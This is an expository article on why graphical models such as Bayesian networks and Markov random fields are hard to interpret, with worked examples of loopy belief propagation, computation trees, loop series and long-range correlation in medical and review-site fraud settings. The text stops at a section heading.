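# Why graphical models are hard to interpret, compared with deep networks and high-dimensional linear models

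## Three kinds of model and what it means to explain one

A graphical model is a probability distribution over many variables, written as a product of small tables and drawn as a graph. Each node stands for one variable, such as a disease, a symptom or an account on a review site, and each edge joins two variables that depend directly on each other. Doctors use these models for diagnosis, and fraud investigators use them to find suspicious accounts. In both cases, the user enters the values of the known variables and gets back a probability for an unknown one.

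Several classifications of machine-learning models count graphical models as interpretable, meaning that a person can understand them without the help of a second model. Their variables have names, and anyone can read their tables. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Arrieta et al., 2020) groups Bayesian models with linear regression and decision trees as models that need no separate explanation method. The doctoral thesis *Explainable Bayesian networks* (Derks, 2024) also calls these models transparent, but adds that they would benefit from better methods for explaining their results after the fact. Such methods would help because a user can read every table and still not find the probability they want. A procedure has to compute it from the tables together, and that procedure can be long.

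### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graphical model whose edges are arrows that form no directed cycle, so that nobody can follow the arrows away from a variable and come back to it. The variables with arrows into X are the parents of X, and X has a table of probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

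P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | pa(xᵢ))

Here pa(xᵢ) stands for the values of the parents of variable i. A single table over n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is more than a billion for 30 variables. The product needs at most 120 numbers if none of the 30 variables has more than two parents. Mihaljević, Bielza and Larrañaga (2021), in *Bayesian networks for interpretable machine learning and optimization*, point out that this reduction helps people as well as computers, since no expert could understand the full table.

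*Surfing the waves of explanation*, a set of lecture slides by Renooij, uses a small medical network that contains a chain of three variables: metastatic cancer (M), brain tumour (B) and a positive CT scan (T), with arrows M → B → T. The factorisation is P(M, B, T) = P(M) P(B | M) P(T | B), and five numbers specify the tables. The probability of cancer is 0.20. The probability of a brain tumour is 0.20 with cancer and 0.05 without it. The probability of a positive scan is 0.95 with a tumour and 0.10 without one. Each number has a plain meaning, and a doctor could check it against experience.

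Suppose the scan is positive. The probability of a tumour and a positive scan is 0.076, and the probability of a positive scan without a tumour is 0.092. The probability of a tumour therefore rises from 8% to 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.092), or about 45%. The probability of cancer also rises, from 20% to 32%, although no arrow joins cancer to the scan. Neither 45% nor 32% is among the five numbers.

The graph also shows which variables can matter to which others, through a rule called d-separation. A path between two variables is blocked if it passes through an observed variable, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. Where two arrows do meet head to head, the path is blocked unless that variable or one of its descendants is observed. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given the observations. In the chain above, once a doctor knows for certain whether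 there is a tumour, the scan gives no further information about cancer. The head-to-head case surprises people. Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, illustrate it with a textbook network in which tuberculosis and lung cancer are independent causes of one finding. The finding raises the probability of both diseases. If the patient then turns out to have tuberculosis, the probability of lung cancer falls again, because tuberculosis already accounts for the finding. This is usually called explaining away.

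Even the arrows, which look like the most open part of the model, need some care, because an arrow does not necessarily mean that one variable causes another. Reversing both arrows in the scan example, to T → B → M, gives a network that can represent exactly the same distribution with different tables. Renooij warns about reading arrows as causal, and Mihaljević and colleagues note that untrained users can find an arrow's direction confusing when it has no causal meaning.

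### Markov random fields

A Markov random field is a graphical model with undirected edges, which may form cycles. In place of conditional probabilities it has compatibility tables, one for each edge, whose numbers express how strongly the two neighbours favour each pair of values. Each variable may also have a prior leaning of its own. With φᵢ for the leaning of variable i and ψᵢⱼ for the compatibility table on the edge between i and j, the distribution is

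P(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/Z) ∏ᵢ φᵢ(xᵢ) ∏ᵢⱼ ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second product runs over the edges and Z is the constant that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. (Some fields have tables over larger groups of variables; the pairwise form is enough for what follows.)

*Scalable Explanation of Inferences on Large Graphs* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses a field of three variables in one of its proofs. We can treat the variables as three accounts on a review site, each either honest or fraudulent. Account X has edges to Y and W, but Y and W have no edge between them. X has no leaning (0.5 honest, 0.5 fraudulent), Y leans towards honest (0.8, 0.2) and W leans towards fraudulent (0.1, 0.9). Both compatibility tables hold 0.99 for accounts that are alike and 0.01 for accounts that differ.

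In the full distribution, the probability that neighbouring accounts X and Y are alike is 0.973, not the 0.99 in the table, because W favours the opposite value of X. Multiplying every entry in a compatibility table by ten would not change the distribution, because Z would also grow tenfold. A compatibility entry therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike "95% of tumours give a positive scan", and to that extent a Markov random field is harder to read than a Bayesian network, even before anyone uses it to answer a question.

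### Evidence, beliefs and messages

Evidence is whatever the user supplies: the observed values of some variables, or the prior leanings given to single variables. The exact posterior of a variable is the distribution that the model implies for it once the evidence is in. When the evidence e consists of observed values, it has a simple formula,

P(x | e) = Σ P(x, e, y) / P(e),

with the sum running over all combinations y of values of the remaining variables. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of terms, so in practice people use an inference procedure that avoids writing out the sum. The distribution which such a procedure computes for a variable is its belief. A belief may or may not equal the exact posterior, and the difference matters for explanation. An account of the exact posterior concerns the model, whereas an account of a belief concerns a particular computation as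 well.

The procedure that Chen and colleagues set out to explain is belief propagation. It computes a message in each direction along each edge. The message from i to j is a distribution over the values of j, and it expresses what the part of the graph on i's side implies about j. To compute it, the algorithm takes the prior leaning of i, multiplies it by all the messages coming into i except the one from j, and passes the result through the compatibility table between i and j:

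mᵢ→ⱼ(xⱼ) = (1/Zⱼ) Σ ψᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) φᵢ(xᵢ) ∏ₖ mₖ→ᵢ(xᵢ)

The sum runs over the values of xᵢ, the product runs over the neighbours k of i other than j, and Zⱼ rescales the message so that it adds up to 1. The algorithm starts from uniform messages and repeats the updates until they stop changing. The belief in variable i is then its own leaning times all the incoming messages, again rescaled:

b(xᵢ) ∝ φᵢ(xᵢ) ∏ₖ mₖ→ᵢ(xᵢ)

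For the three accounts, a pocket calculator is enough to work out the messages. The message from Y to X is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794 for honest and 0.206 for fraudulent. The message from W to X is 0.108 for honest and 0.892 for fraudulent. Multiplying these value by value and rescaling gives a belief of 32% that X is honest and 68% that it is fraudulent. Messages also travel in the other direction, from X to Y and W. Y started with a leaning of 80% towards honest but ends with a belief of only 34% that it is honest, because W's strong leaning towards fraudulent reaches Y through X.

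On a tree, a graph without cycles, the messages stop changing after a limited number of rounds and every belief equals the exact posterior. *Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2008) traces the algorithm to Judea Pearl, who derived it for exact inference in trees. Others then applied the same updates to graphs with cycles. On those graphs the result is only approximate, according to *Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* (Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss, 2004).

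Bayesian networks also have this problem, even though they have no directed cycles. In an example from Mihaljević and colleagues, age influences both neuronal atrophy and stroke, and both of those influence dementia. Without the arrowheads, these four variables form a loop, and messages can travel round it.

### Linear models and feed-forward networks

A linear model computes its output as a weighted sum of its inputs, y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ. Each coefficient βⱼ is the change in the output when input j increases by one unit and the other inputs stay the same. Logistic regression passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to turn it into a probability. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models this way and cites interpretability as a reason. A linear model can have any number of coefficients, and its computation is still one round of multiplying and adding. The literature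 calls a model of fixed form with thousands of coefficients or more a high-dimensional parametric model.

A feed-forward neural network stacks such sums in layers. The first layer computes h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), where x is the list of inputs, W₁ is a table of weights, b₁ is a list of constants and σ is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry. The second layer does the same to h₁, and so on up to the output. A network with many layers is called a deep network. A network with 1,000 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output already has 110,301 parameters. Training sets all of them together, and nobody decides beforehand what any of the 200 units between the inputs and the output will represent.

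Linear models and deep networks compute a given output from given inputs, but a graphical model has no fixed direction. The same five numbers in the scan example yield the probability of a tumour given a scan, of a positive scan given cancer, or of cancer given both, and each question requires a different computation. A single explanation can often cover a whole linear model, because the coefficients apply in the same way to every input. For a graphical model, an explanation of one answer may be of little use in explaining the next.

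### What transparency requires

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three properties people mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can use the input and parameters to work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training algorithm. One can prove that training converges to a unique solution for a linear model, but generally not for a deep network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these terms to sort its candidate models.

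The last of them, algorithmic transparency, has changed its meaning. Lipton's definition concerns the learning algorithm, but Arrieta and colleagues define the term as the user's ability to follow how a model gets from input to output, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) and the 2026 study define it in much the same way. The change hardly matters for a linear model, but it matters a lot for a graphical model, because learning the tables and computing an answer from them are separate jobs with separate algorithms. Mihaljević and colleagues credit Bayesian networks with algorithmic transparency because learning one is mostly a search over graphs followed by the fitting of distributions. This applies Lipton's definition fairly, but it doesn't test whether a user can follow the inference procedure.

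Lipton observed that the number of nodes in a decision tree can grow much faster than the path from the root to a leaf, so a huge tree may still give answers that are easy to follow. He therefore suggested two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed to produce an output. A graphical model can be small and still require a very long computation. The network of 30 variables with its 120 numbers would fit on a page or two, but the sum for one variable with no evidence, written out in full, has more than half a billion terms for each value. Better algorithms often shorten the computation drastically, but they use intermediate quantities that are not part of the model.

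Arrieta and colleagues describe three levels of transparency for a Bayesian model. The model is simulatable if its intended audience can directly understand the variables and the statistical relationships among them. If the relationships involve so many variables that an analyst must break them down into smaller parts, the model is only decomposable. If even the parts can't be interpreted and the model can be analyzed only with mathematical tools, it has only algorithmic transparency. They say that a model at any of these levels needs no further explanation method. They say the same of linear regression, but multi-layer neural networks meet none of their criteria and do need such methods. None of these conditions depends on how the probabilities are computed, so the three-account field and a million-account field with the same simple tables would differ only in size.

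### Explaining the model, the reasoning or the evidence

Research on explaining Bayesian networks is older than this vocabulary. It grew out of expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that gave specialist advice, above all in medicine. An experiment in the project behind MYCIN, an early medical advice system, showed that physicians were very reluctant to accept a machine's recommendation if they did not understand where it came from. MYCIN used rules and could list the ones it had applied. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, argue that Bayesian networks need explanation more than rule-based systems did. Inference in a Bayesian network follows the laws of probability and is not designed to imitate a human expert, so its steps do not resemble anything a doctor would do.

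Lacave and Díez sorted the available methods by what they explain.

- **Explanation of the model** displays the contents of the network, in words or as a picture. It helps experts to build and correct a network, and it can teach a newcomer about the subject.
- **Explanation of reasoning** justifies a result and the process that led to it. It also covers why an expected result failed to appear, and what the result would have been with different observations.
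- **Explanation of evidence** looks for the values of the unobserved variables that best account for what has been observed. In the dementia network of Mihaljević and colleagues, the best account of a patient's paralysis is that the patient is 65 or older and has had a stroke, with neither neuronal atrophy nor dementia.

Derks and de Waal later added explanation of decisions, which covers whether a user knows enough to act and, if not, what more information to collect. They left explanation of the model out of their scheme because they wanted to help users understand how and why a prediction came about.

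The word "explanation" has several meanings here. Mihaljević and colleagues caution that many tools for "explaining" a Bayesian network merely draw its graph, whereas for a neural network the word usually refers to a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The explanation in the dementia example is about the patient and can leave the computation entirely unexplained. Only explanation of reasoning directly addresses the opening puzzle, since the model itself was never hidden. Lacave and Díez divide explanation of reasoning by level. A micro-level explanation accounts for the change in one variable through changes in its neighbours, and a macro-level explanation follows the main paths from the evidence to the conclusion. For account Y above, the micro-level explanation is that X is probably fraudulent, and the macro-level explanation goes back to W.

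### The claim of Chen and colleagues

A graphical model's reasoning can be hard to follow even when its variables have names and its tables can be inspected. The abstract of Chen and colleagues attributes this to "the cyclic and long-range dependencies and the byzantine inference procedures", and contrasts this with deep networks and high-dimensional parametric models. They argue from the message equation that the belief in X depends on every message that can reach X, so a complete explanation has to trace each message back to its origin. On a large graph, the trace goes through many steps to variables far from X, and if the graph has a cycle, it can return to the message it started from. They conclude that a complete trace is hardly interpretable, and their method, GraphExp, replaces it with a small tree on which X gets nearly the same belief.

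Mihaljević and colleagues instead hold that a Bayesian network is simulatable unless it is excessively large, which makes size the obstacle. In their survey, Arrieta and colleagues point to overly complex or cumbersome variables. The evidence in the 2019 paper is not enough to tell which view is right. Its ten networks range from 2,708 nodes to more than a million, and its main experiments measure how closely a small subgraph reproduces a belief. They do not compare a graph full of cycles with a tree of the same size, or a long chain with a short one. The proposed remedy also works partly by reducing size, since the explaining trees in the main experiments have at most five variables.

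If size is the obstacle, a tree of a thousand variables should be harder to explain than a dense field of ten. But if Chen and colleagues are right, the dense field could well be harder, and a large tree should be manageable wherever distant variables have little influence on the answer.

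## How cycles let a belief feed back on itself

Even a triangle, the smallest graph with a cycle, can push a belief far from the exact posterior. Suppose three accounts on a review site, X, Y and Z, have an edge between each pair. Every compatibility table has 0.9 for accounts that are alike and 0.1 for accounts that differ. The only other evidence is about X, and it gives a 70% probability that X is fraudulent. Y and Z each start at 50%.

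We can compute the exact posterior of X by summing over the four combinations of values for Y and Z. If X is fraudulent, the combination in which Y and Z are also fraudulent has weight 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and each of the other three has weight 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, for a total of 0.756. The tables are symmetric between fraudulent and honest, so the total is also 0.756 if X is honest. The neighbours therefore don't change the exact posterior of X, which equals its own leaning of 0.70, whereas belief propagation gives 0.90.

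### Three laps round the triangle

In the first round, X sends Y the message 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for fraudulent. In the second round, Y passes this through its table with Z and sends 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.1 = 0.628. In the third, Z does the same and sends X 0.602. Messages also travel the other way, from X through Z and Y, so X receives 0.602 from both neighbours. Its belief is then proportional to 0.7 × 0.602 × 0.602 for fraudulent and 0.3 × 0.398 × 0.398 for honest, which normalises to a 0.84 probability of fraudulent.

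Both messages consist entirely of X's own leaning, weakened by three passes through a table. When a variable sends a message to a neighbour, the message equation leaves out what came from that neighbour. This stops information from going straight back along the edge it arrived by, but here X's leaning returns along a different edge from the one it left by. X's next message to Y therefore includes that leaning as if it were new evidence, and is now 0.72 instead of 0.66.

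| Rounds | Message from each neighbour to X | Belief that X is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.602 | 0.843 |
| 6 | 0.643 | 0.883 |
| 9 | 0.658 | 0.896 |
| Limit | 0.665 | 0.902 |

Y ends with a belief of 0.88, but its exact posterior is 0.69. Deleting the edge between Y and Z makes the graph a tree and lowers the belief in X to 0.70, which is correct. So an edge between two accounts we know nothing about raises the belief in a third by 20 percentage points.

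The size of the error depends on how much the signal weakens as it travels around the cycle. With tables of 0.6 and 0.4, the triangle gives X a belief of 0.703. In a ring of ten accounts with the original tables, the belief is 0.74, so the larger graph produces a smaller error. Ravanbakhsh's lecture slides, *Loopy BP and Bethe Free Energy* (2019), list two settings in which belief propagation works well despite cycles, and the triangle fits neither. The settings are graphs that look like trees around each variable and dense graphs with weak interactions.

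### The unrolled tree

Tatikonda and Jordan (2002), in *Loopy Belief Propagation and Gibbs Measures*, describe exactly what the algorithm computes on a graph with cycles, using the computation tree, which they credit to a 2000 paper by Yair Weiss. The tree starts at the target variable and follows every path of n steps through the graph that never turns straight back along the edge it has just used. Each step adds a new node to the tree, even if the path has already visited that variable. The copies carry the same leanings and tables as the originals. If the starting messages are uniform, as they are here, the belief in the target variable after n rounds equals the exact posterior at the root of this tree.

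For the triangle, the tree is two chains that start from the same root, one running X–Y–Z–X–Y–Z and so on, the other X–Z–Y–X–Z–Y and so on. The tree contains three copies of X after three rounds and seven after nine, each with its own 70% leaning towards fraudulent. The belief of 0.90 is therefore correct for a different model, in which a long line of accounts each supply independent evidence.

The complete explanation that Chen and colleagues consider, in which one traces each message back to its origin, is a walk down this tree. A program that stops after nine rounds has a finite history, and the trace ends at the uniform starting messages. But the limit has no such history. At the limit, the message m from Z to X, written as the probability of fraudulent minus the probability of honest, satisfies

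m = 0.512 (0.4 + m) / (1 + 0.4m)

where 0.4 is X's leaning on the same scale and 0.512 is what survives of a message after three tables. The message appears on both sides. Chen and colleagues give the verbal equivalent as "a user is fraudulent because it is fraudulent".

One could cut the trace off after a few laps if the distant copies had little effect on the belief. Tatikonda and Jordan give a condition under which this is so. The strength of an edge here is the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest entries in its table. If the strengths of the edges at each variable add up to less than 2, the algorithm converges to the same beliefs from any starting messages. Under a much stricter version of the condition, the error from stopping at depth n also shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ⁿ. In a triangle, the first condition allows compatibilities up to about 0.73 and the second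 only up to about 0.53. Our triangle violates both and still converges, so the conditions are far from necessary.

The triangle's tree stays narrow because each variable has only two neighbours. With four accounts and an edge between every pair, the tree has 3,070 nodes after ten rounds. Cycles can therefore make the trace very long even when the graph is tiny, whereas a tree-shaped graph of 3,000 accounts would need no copies.

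### Several answers, or none

With four accounts, the error can be much worse. Suppose all six edges have the same tables of 0.9 and 0.1, and one account leans 51% towards fraudulent while the others have no leaning. The exact posterior of that account is still 51%, by the same symmetry argument, but belief propagation gives all four accounts a 99.8% probability of being fraudulent.

Without the 51% leaning, there is no evidence at all, and the message equations have at least three solutions, called fixed points. The belief that an account is fraudulent is 50% for all four accounts in one solution, 99.8% in another and 0.2% in the third. The algorithm stays at 50% if the starting messages are uniform, but if they lean even slightly towards fraudulent or honest, it ends at the corresponding extreme. The answer then depends on the starting messages, which are not part of the model, so someone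 who reads only the graph, the tables and the evidence can't work out why the accounts look fraudulent.

Suppose we swap the table entries, so that neighbours favour different values, and start from messages that lean slightly towards fraudulent. If all messages are updated at once, the beliefs never settle: all four accounts alternate between 99.8% fraudulent in one round and 0.2% in the next. Tatikonda and Jordan interpret such oscillation as a jump between different distributions on the infinite computation tree, all of which fit the same local tables. Practitioners often avoid oscillation by damping, which means mixing each new message with the previous one, or by updating the messages one after another. Ravanbakhsh recommends both. These methods help the algorithm settle, but they don't make the settled belief exact.

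The standard account of these fixed points comes from Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss, and it replaces the history of the messages with a quantity called the Bethe free energy. It builds on the fact that exact inference is a minimisation problem. Among all distributions over the variables, the model's own distribution is the one that best combines agreement with the tables and high entropy (a measure of uncertainty). Since nobody can search over all distributions on a large graph, the Bethe version uses only beliefs bᵢ about single variables and bᵢⱼ about neighbouring pairs:

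F = −Σᵢⱼ Σ bᵢⱼ ln ψᵢⱼ − Σᵢ Σ bᵢ ln φᵢ − Σᵢⱼ H(bᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ (dᵢ − 1) H(bᵢ)

H stands for entropy and dᵢ for the number of neighbours variable i has. The first two terms are low when the beliefs agree with the tables and the leanings. The other two estimate the entropy of the whole distribution by adding up the entropies of the pairs, then correcting for having counted each variable once for every edge it touches. The fixed points of belief propagation are the points where F is stationary, subject to the constraints that each belief adds up to 1 and each pair's belief agrees with the beliefs about its two variables.

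On a tree, this problem is equivalent to the exact one. Ravanbakhsh points out two problems on a graph with cycles. First, the entropy estimate is no longer exact, and F can have several stationary points, as with the four accounts. Second, beliefs that are locally consistent may not come from any joint distribution. Suppose each account in a triangle is equally likely to be honest or fraudulent, and each pair is certain to differ. The probabilities for each pair are consistent with those for its two accounts, but no joint distribution has these properties, because three accounts with two possible values cannot all differ from one another.

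The free energy F explains why there can be several answers, without requiring us to trace influence around a cycle endlessly. But it does little to explain why the model suspects account X, because whether F is stationary depends on all the beliefs in the graph together.

### Exact repairs and what they cost

Some methods recover the exact posterior from the computation tree or from the beliefs themselves. They remove the error in the triangle, but they soon become unmanageable on larger graphs.

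*Counting independent sets up to the tree threshold* (Weitz, 2006) introduced a tree representation for comparing a general graph with a tree, which later work calls the self-avoiding-walk tree. A branch ends as soon as it returns to a variable it has already visited, and that final copy of the variable gets a fixed value in place of its usual leaning. The lecture notes *Approximate Counting and Mixing Time of Markov Chains* give the rule for choosing that value, which uses an arbitrary ordering of the variables. When a path returns to a variable, the copy gets one value if the neighbour through which the path left comes earlier in the order than the neighbour through which it returned, and the other value otherwise.

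In the triangle, one path from X goes through Y and then Z before returning to X, and the other goes the opposite way. The rule therefore fixes one copy of X as fraudulent and the other as honest. After three tables, the message for fraudulent is 0.756 from the first copy and 0.244 from the second. The product of the two messages is the same for both values of X, so the belief in X is 0.70.

*TP Decoding* (2007) shows that, in general, for fields of two-valued variables, the root of the self-avoiding-walk tree has the variable's true probability. The idea is usually named after Weitz, but *Novel Bounds on Marginal Probabilities* (2008) notes that it already appears in 2005 work by Scott and Sokal.

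The tree is finite, so a trace through it ends, but the number of paths grows very quickly on dense graphs. Ten variables with an edge between every pair give nearly a million self-avoiding paths from any one variable, whereas the direct sum over the other nine has 512 terms for each value of the tenth. The tree is useful on large graphs where influence fades quickly with distance, because one can then cut the branches short. For Weitz's problem, counting sets of nodes with no edges between them, this gives a polynomial-time approximation as long as influence fades exponentially on a regular tree of the same degree.

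Even the seven-node tree for the triangle is an odd explanation. It gives X a 70% probability of being fraudulent by assuming that X is fraudulent at the end of one route and honest at the end of the other. An investigator would learn nothing about the accounts from these assumptions, and a different ordering would swap them.

The loop series starts from the finished beliefs instead. Chertkov and Chernyak (2006), in *Loop series for discrete statistical models on graphs*, showed that the normalising constant Z equals belief propagation's estimate of it, multiplied by one plus a finite sum. Each term in the sum belongs to a generalised loop, a set of edges that may branch but has no loose ends. Watanabe and Fukumizu (2008), in *Loop series expansion with propagation diagrams*, derived a corresponding formula for the probability of a single variable. For a variable on a graph's only cycle it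 reduces to

p(x) = (b(x) + r b(x′)) / (1 + r)

where b is the belief, x′ is the opposite value and r is the product of the correlations between neighbours round the cycle, calculated from the beliefs. In the triangle, those correlations are 0.689, 0.689 and 0.708, so r = 0.336. The formula gives (0.902 + 0.336 × 0.098) / 1.336 = 0.70.

This explains the belief better than the fixed copies do, because it separates the result of local reasoning from the cycle's effect on it, and r measures how much of a signal remains after one lap. Watanabe and Fukumizu also use the formula to rederive Weiss's result that when a graph has only one cycle, the belief for a variable on that cycle is always on the correct side of 50%. In our triangle, the echo could make X's leaning look stronger but could not reverse it. The guarantee does not extend to variables that are connected to the cycle but not on it.

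With more cycles, the explanation is no longer simple. The example Chertkov and Chernyak use to illustrate their series has only four variables and four tables, but it already has fourteen loop terms. Watanabe and Fukumizu prove a bound on the number of terms that is exact when no variable has more than three neighbours. By their formula, a field of 38 variables with three neighbours each has about 41 billion terms, about 30% of the 137 billion in the direct sum for one value. They suggest keeping only the terms for the most important loops, as a heuristic correction.

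### Feedback that belongs to the model

An undirected edge expresses compatibility, and nothing in the triangle's distribution goes round in circles. Some models do contain feedback, for example when a price affects demand and demand affects the price. Bayesian networks exclude directed cycles, so these cyclic causal models are a separate family. Take two quantities that depend on each other:

x = ay + u  
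y = bx + v

where u and v are independent noise terms. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = (u + av) / (1 − ab). If v rises by one unit, x therefore rises by a / (1 − ab). With a = b = 0.5 this is 0.67, although the coefficient on the arrow from y to x is only 0.5. We get the same number by following the influence lap by lap: 0.5 arrives directly, 0.125 after one circuit, 0.031 after two, and so on.

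Adding up the laps is correct here because the influence really circulates in the equations. In the triangle, the laps exist only in the algorithm, and the exact posterior includes none of them. A trace of those laps describes an error rather than the model, even though it can look just as circular as a trace of the linear case. The linear case also shows that endless recursion can have a short explanation, since "a direct effect of 0.5, plus 0.17 through the loop" covers the whole infinite series.

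Directed cycles also make it unreliable to read independence off the graph. Suppose the two strengths a and b vary from case to case, each equally likely to be 0 or 0.8, independently of each other and of the noise. The graph now has arrows a → x and b → y as well as the pair of arrows between x and y. By ordinary d-separation, a and b are independent given x and y, because x or y blocks every path between them.

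But suppose we observe x = y = 0. Strong feedback spreads out the values of x and y, which multiplies their probability density at zero by 1 − ab. The combination where a and b are both 0.8 therefore has weight 0.36, and the other three have weight 1. The chance that a is 0.8 is still 50% if b is 0, but falls to 0.36 / 1.36, or 26%, if b is 0.8. So a and b are dependent given this observation, even though d-separation implies that they are independent.

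A stricter rule, σ-separation, avoids this false conclusion. When a path passes through an observed variable where the arrows do not meet head to head, the variable blocks the path only if one of its outgoing arrows on that path leaves its feedback loop. In this graph, the arrow from x to y stays inside the loop, so observing x does not block the path, and the rule does not imply that a and b are independent. The two rules agree on graphs without directed cycles, but with feedback, a reader can safely infer fewer independences from the graph. For linear equations with fixed coefficients, σ-separation is stricter than necessary.

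### The posterior or the belief

In the triangle, explaining why X is probably fraudulent is different from explaining why the system reported 0.90. The probability that X is fraudulent is 0.70, and X's own leaning explains it. Explaining the reported 0.90 also requires the echo of that leaning around the cycle. Someone deciding whether to freeze the account should want the first explanation, while an engineer investigating why the system freezes too many accounts needs the second. On a tree the two explanations are the same, so people can easily forget to say which one they mean.

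Some graphical models, such as dependency networks, have no exact posterior separate from the computation that produces their answers. Dependency networks are directed graphs that allow cycles, and each variable has a table of probabilities given its inputs. Takabatake and Akaho (2021), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, describe how a sampling procedure redraws one variable at a time from its table. The network's distribution is defined as the one the samples settle into, and it has no closed formula. For each new set of observations, the procedure runs again with those values held fixed, and in general no single joint distribution agrees with all the answers. Takabatake and Akaho found these networks roughly as accurate as Bayesian networks and much faster to learn.

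Markov random fields have an exact posterior, but Chen and colleagues judge a small explaining tree by how closely it reproduces the belief. In the triangle, every tree that contains X gives it a belief of 0.70, which is the exact posterior, because a tree has no cycle to carry X's influence back to it. Yet Chen and colleagues' measure, in which zero means perfect agreement with the belief, gives each of these trees a loss of 0.28.

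## How distant variables influence a conclusion

An answer can be hard to explain if it depends on variables many edges away, even on a tree, where belief propagation is exact. Chen and colleagues blame this long-range dependence as well as cycles. How far influence travels depends on the tables, the shape of the graph and the evidence together, so two models with identical tables can behave very differently.

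### The same table on a chain and on a grid

Suppose a review site's accounts form a chain in which every compatibility table has 0.75 for accounts that are alike and 0.25 for accounts that differ, and each account is initially equally likely to be fraudulent or honest. Neighbours match with probability 0.75, so their correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Accounts two edges apart match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so their correlation is 0.25. The correlation halves with each further edge and is about 0.001 after ten. Learning that the account at one end of a ten-edge chain is fraudulent therefore raises the probability of fraud at the other end only from 50% to 50.05%, and an explanation of that probability could safely leave out the first account.

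On a very large square grid, where each account has four neighbours and every edge has the same table, the correlation between two accounts well inside the grid levels off at about 0.91 as the distance between them grows. If one is fraudulent, the other has about a 95% probability of being fraudulent, even with a thousand edges between them.

Physicists know this grid as the two-dimensional Ising model, which they use to study magnets. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found its threshold in 1941. Let t be the correlation that a single edge would produce on a chain, here 0.5. If t is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, correlation on the grid fades to zero with distance. Above the threshold, it settles at

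(1 − 1/s⁴)^(1/4), where s = 2t / (1 − t²).

The threshold corresponds to a table entry of 0.707 for accounts that are alike. With 0.70 in the tables, the correlation between two accounts in the same row is below about 0.001 after 100 edges. With 0.71, it never falls below 0.52, a difference that a reader comparing the two tables would have no reason to expect.

The grid has many routes between two accounts, while the chain has only one. On the grid, an account five steps across and five steps up from another can be reached by 252 routes of ten edges. Each contributes roughly 0.001, for a total of about 0.25. For accounts 50 steps apart in each direction, the shortest routes still add up to about 0.08, whereas the correlation on a chain of 100 edges is less than 10⁻³⁰.

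Longer routes also contribute. The number of routes that start at an account and never visit any account twice grows by a factor of about 2.64 with each extra edge. Each extra edge also halves a route's contribution, so the combined contribution grows by about a third. If t were below 1/2.64, or about 0.379, each route's contribution would shrink faster than the number of routes grew, and influence would certainly fade. The true threshold is a little higher because many routes share edges, so adding up their contributions overstates their effect.

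### Many weak influences

Distant variables can also matter on a tree, where there is only one route to each. Suppose the target account has two neighbours, each of these has two more, and so on for ten levels, with the same tables of 0.75 and 0.25. The last level has 1,024 accounts. Finding that one of them is fraudulent raises the target's probability of fraud from 50% to 50.05%, just as on the chain, but finding that all 1,024 are fraudulent raises it to 70%.

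Review sites can produce this pattern. In *Rigorous Explanation of Inference on Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe an account that looks suspicious because it reviewed dishonest businesses. The beliefs about those businesses may in turn depend on thousands of other reviews. To keep the computation manageable, Liu and colleagues leave out variables beyond a chosen distance, expecting most of the important ones to be nearby. But in the ten-level tree, a cut-off of nine edges would discard all the evidence and leave the target at 50%.

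The belief here has a short explanation, which is that all the accounts at the far end are fraudulent. But this explanation describes a group of 1,024 variables, and no small subset of them would explain the belief. Long-range dependence therefore causes the most trouble for methods that explain a belief by naming a few variables.

### Edges and overall association

An edge in a Markov random field represents the dependence between two variables when all the others stay fixed, so its compatibility table has an exact local meaning. With table entries of 0.75 and 0.25, and every other account fixed, the odds that an account is fraudulent are nine times as high if its neighbour is fraudulent as if its neighbour is honest. This holds on both the chain and the grid.

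The overall association between two variables is measured without holding the other variables fixed. Between neighbours, it is 0.5 on the chain and more than 0.9 on the grid. Two variables can also be clearly associated without an edge between them. The University of Oxford's *Chapter 5 Gaussian Graphical Models* fits a graph to students' marks in five mathematical subjects. In this model, a student's mechanics mark helps predict their statistics mark only because it is evidence of their ability in algebra. Once we know that ability, the mechanics mark adds no information.

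The normalising constant Z makes the overall association depend on every table in the graph. Suppose four accounts form a ring, A–B–C–D, again with tables of 0.75 and 0.25 and no leanings. The weights of all 16 combinations add up to Z = 1.0625, and A and B agree with probability 79%. If the table between C and D is reversed so that it favours accounts that differ, Z falls to 0.9375 and the probability that A and B agree falls to 70%, although no table involving A or B has changed.

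An analyst building such a model can't fill in the table for A and B by counting how often they agree, because that frequency also depends on the table for C and D. A Bayesian network avoids this problem as long as there is no evidence, since each of its tables contains ordinary probabilities that add up to 1. For example, a less reliable CT scanner doesn't change how common cancer is. But the scanner's reliability does change the probability that a patient with a positive scan has cancer, because calculating it requires dividing by the probability of the evidence, P(e), which depends on the scanner.

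### Evidence opens and closes routes

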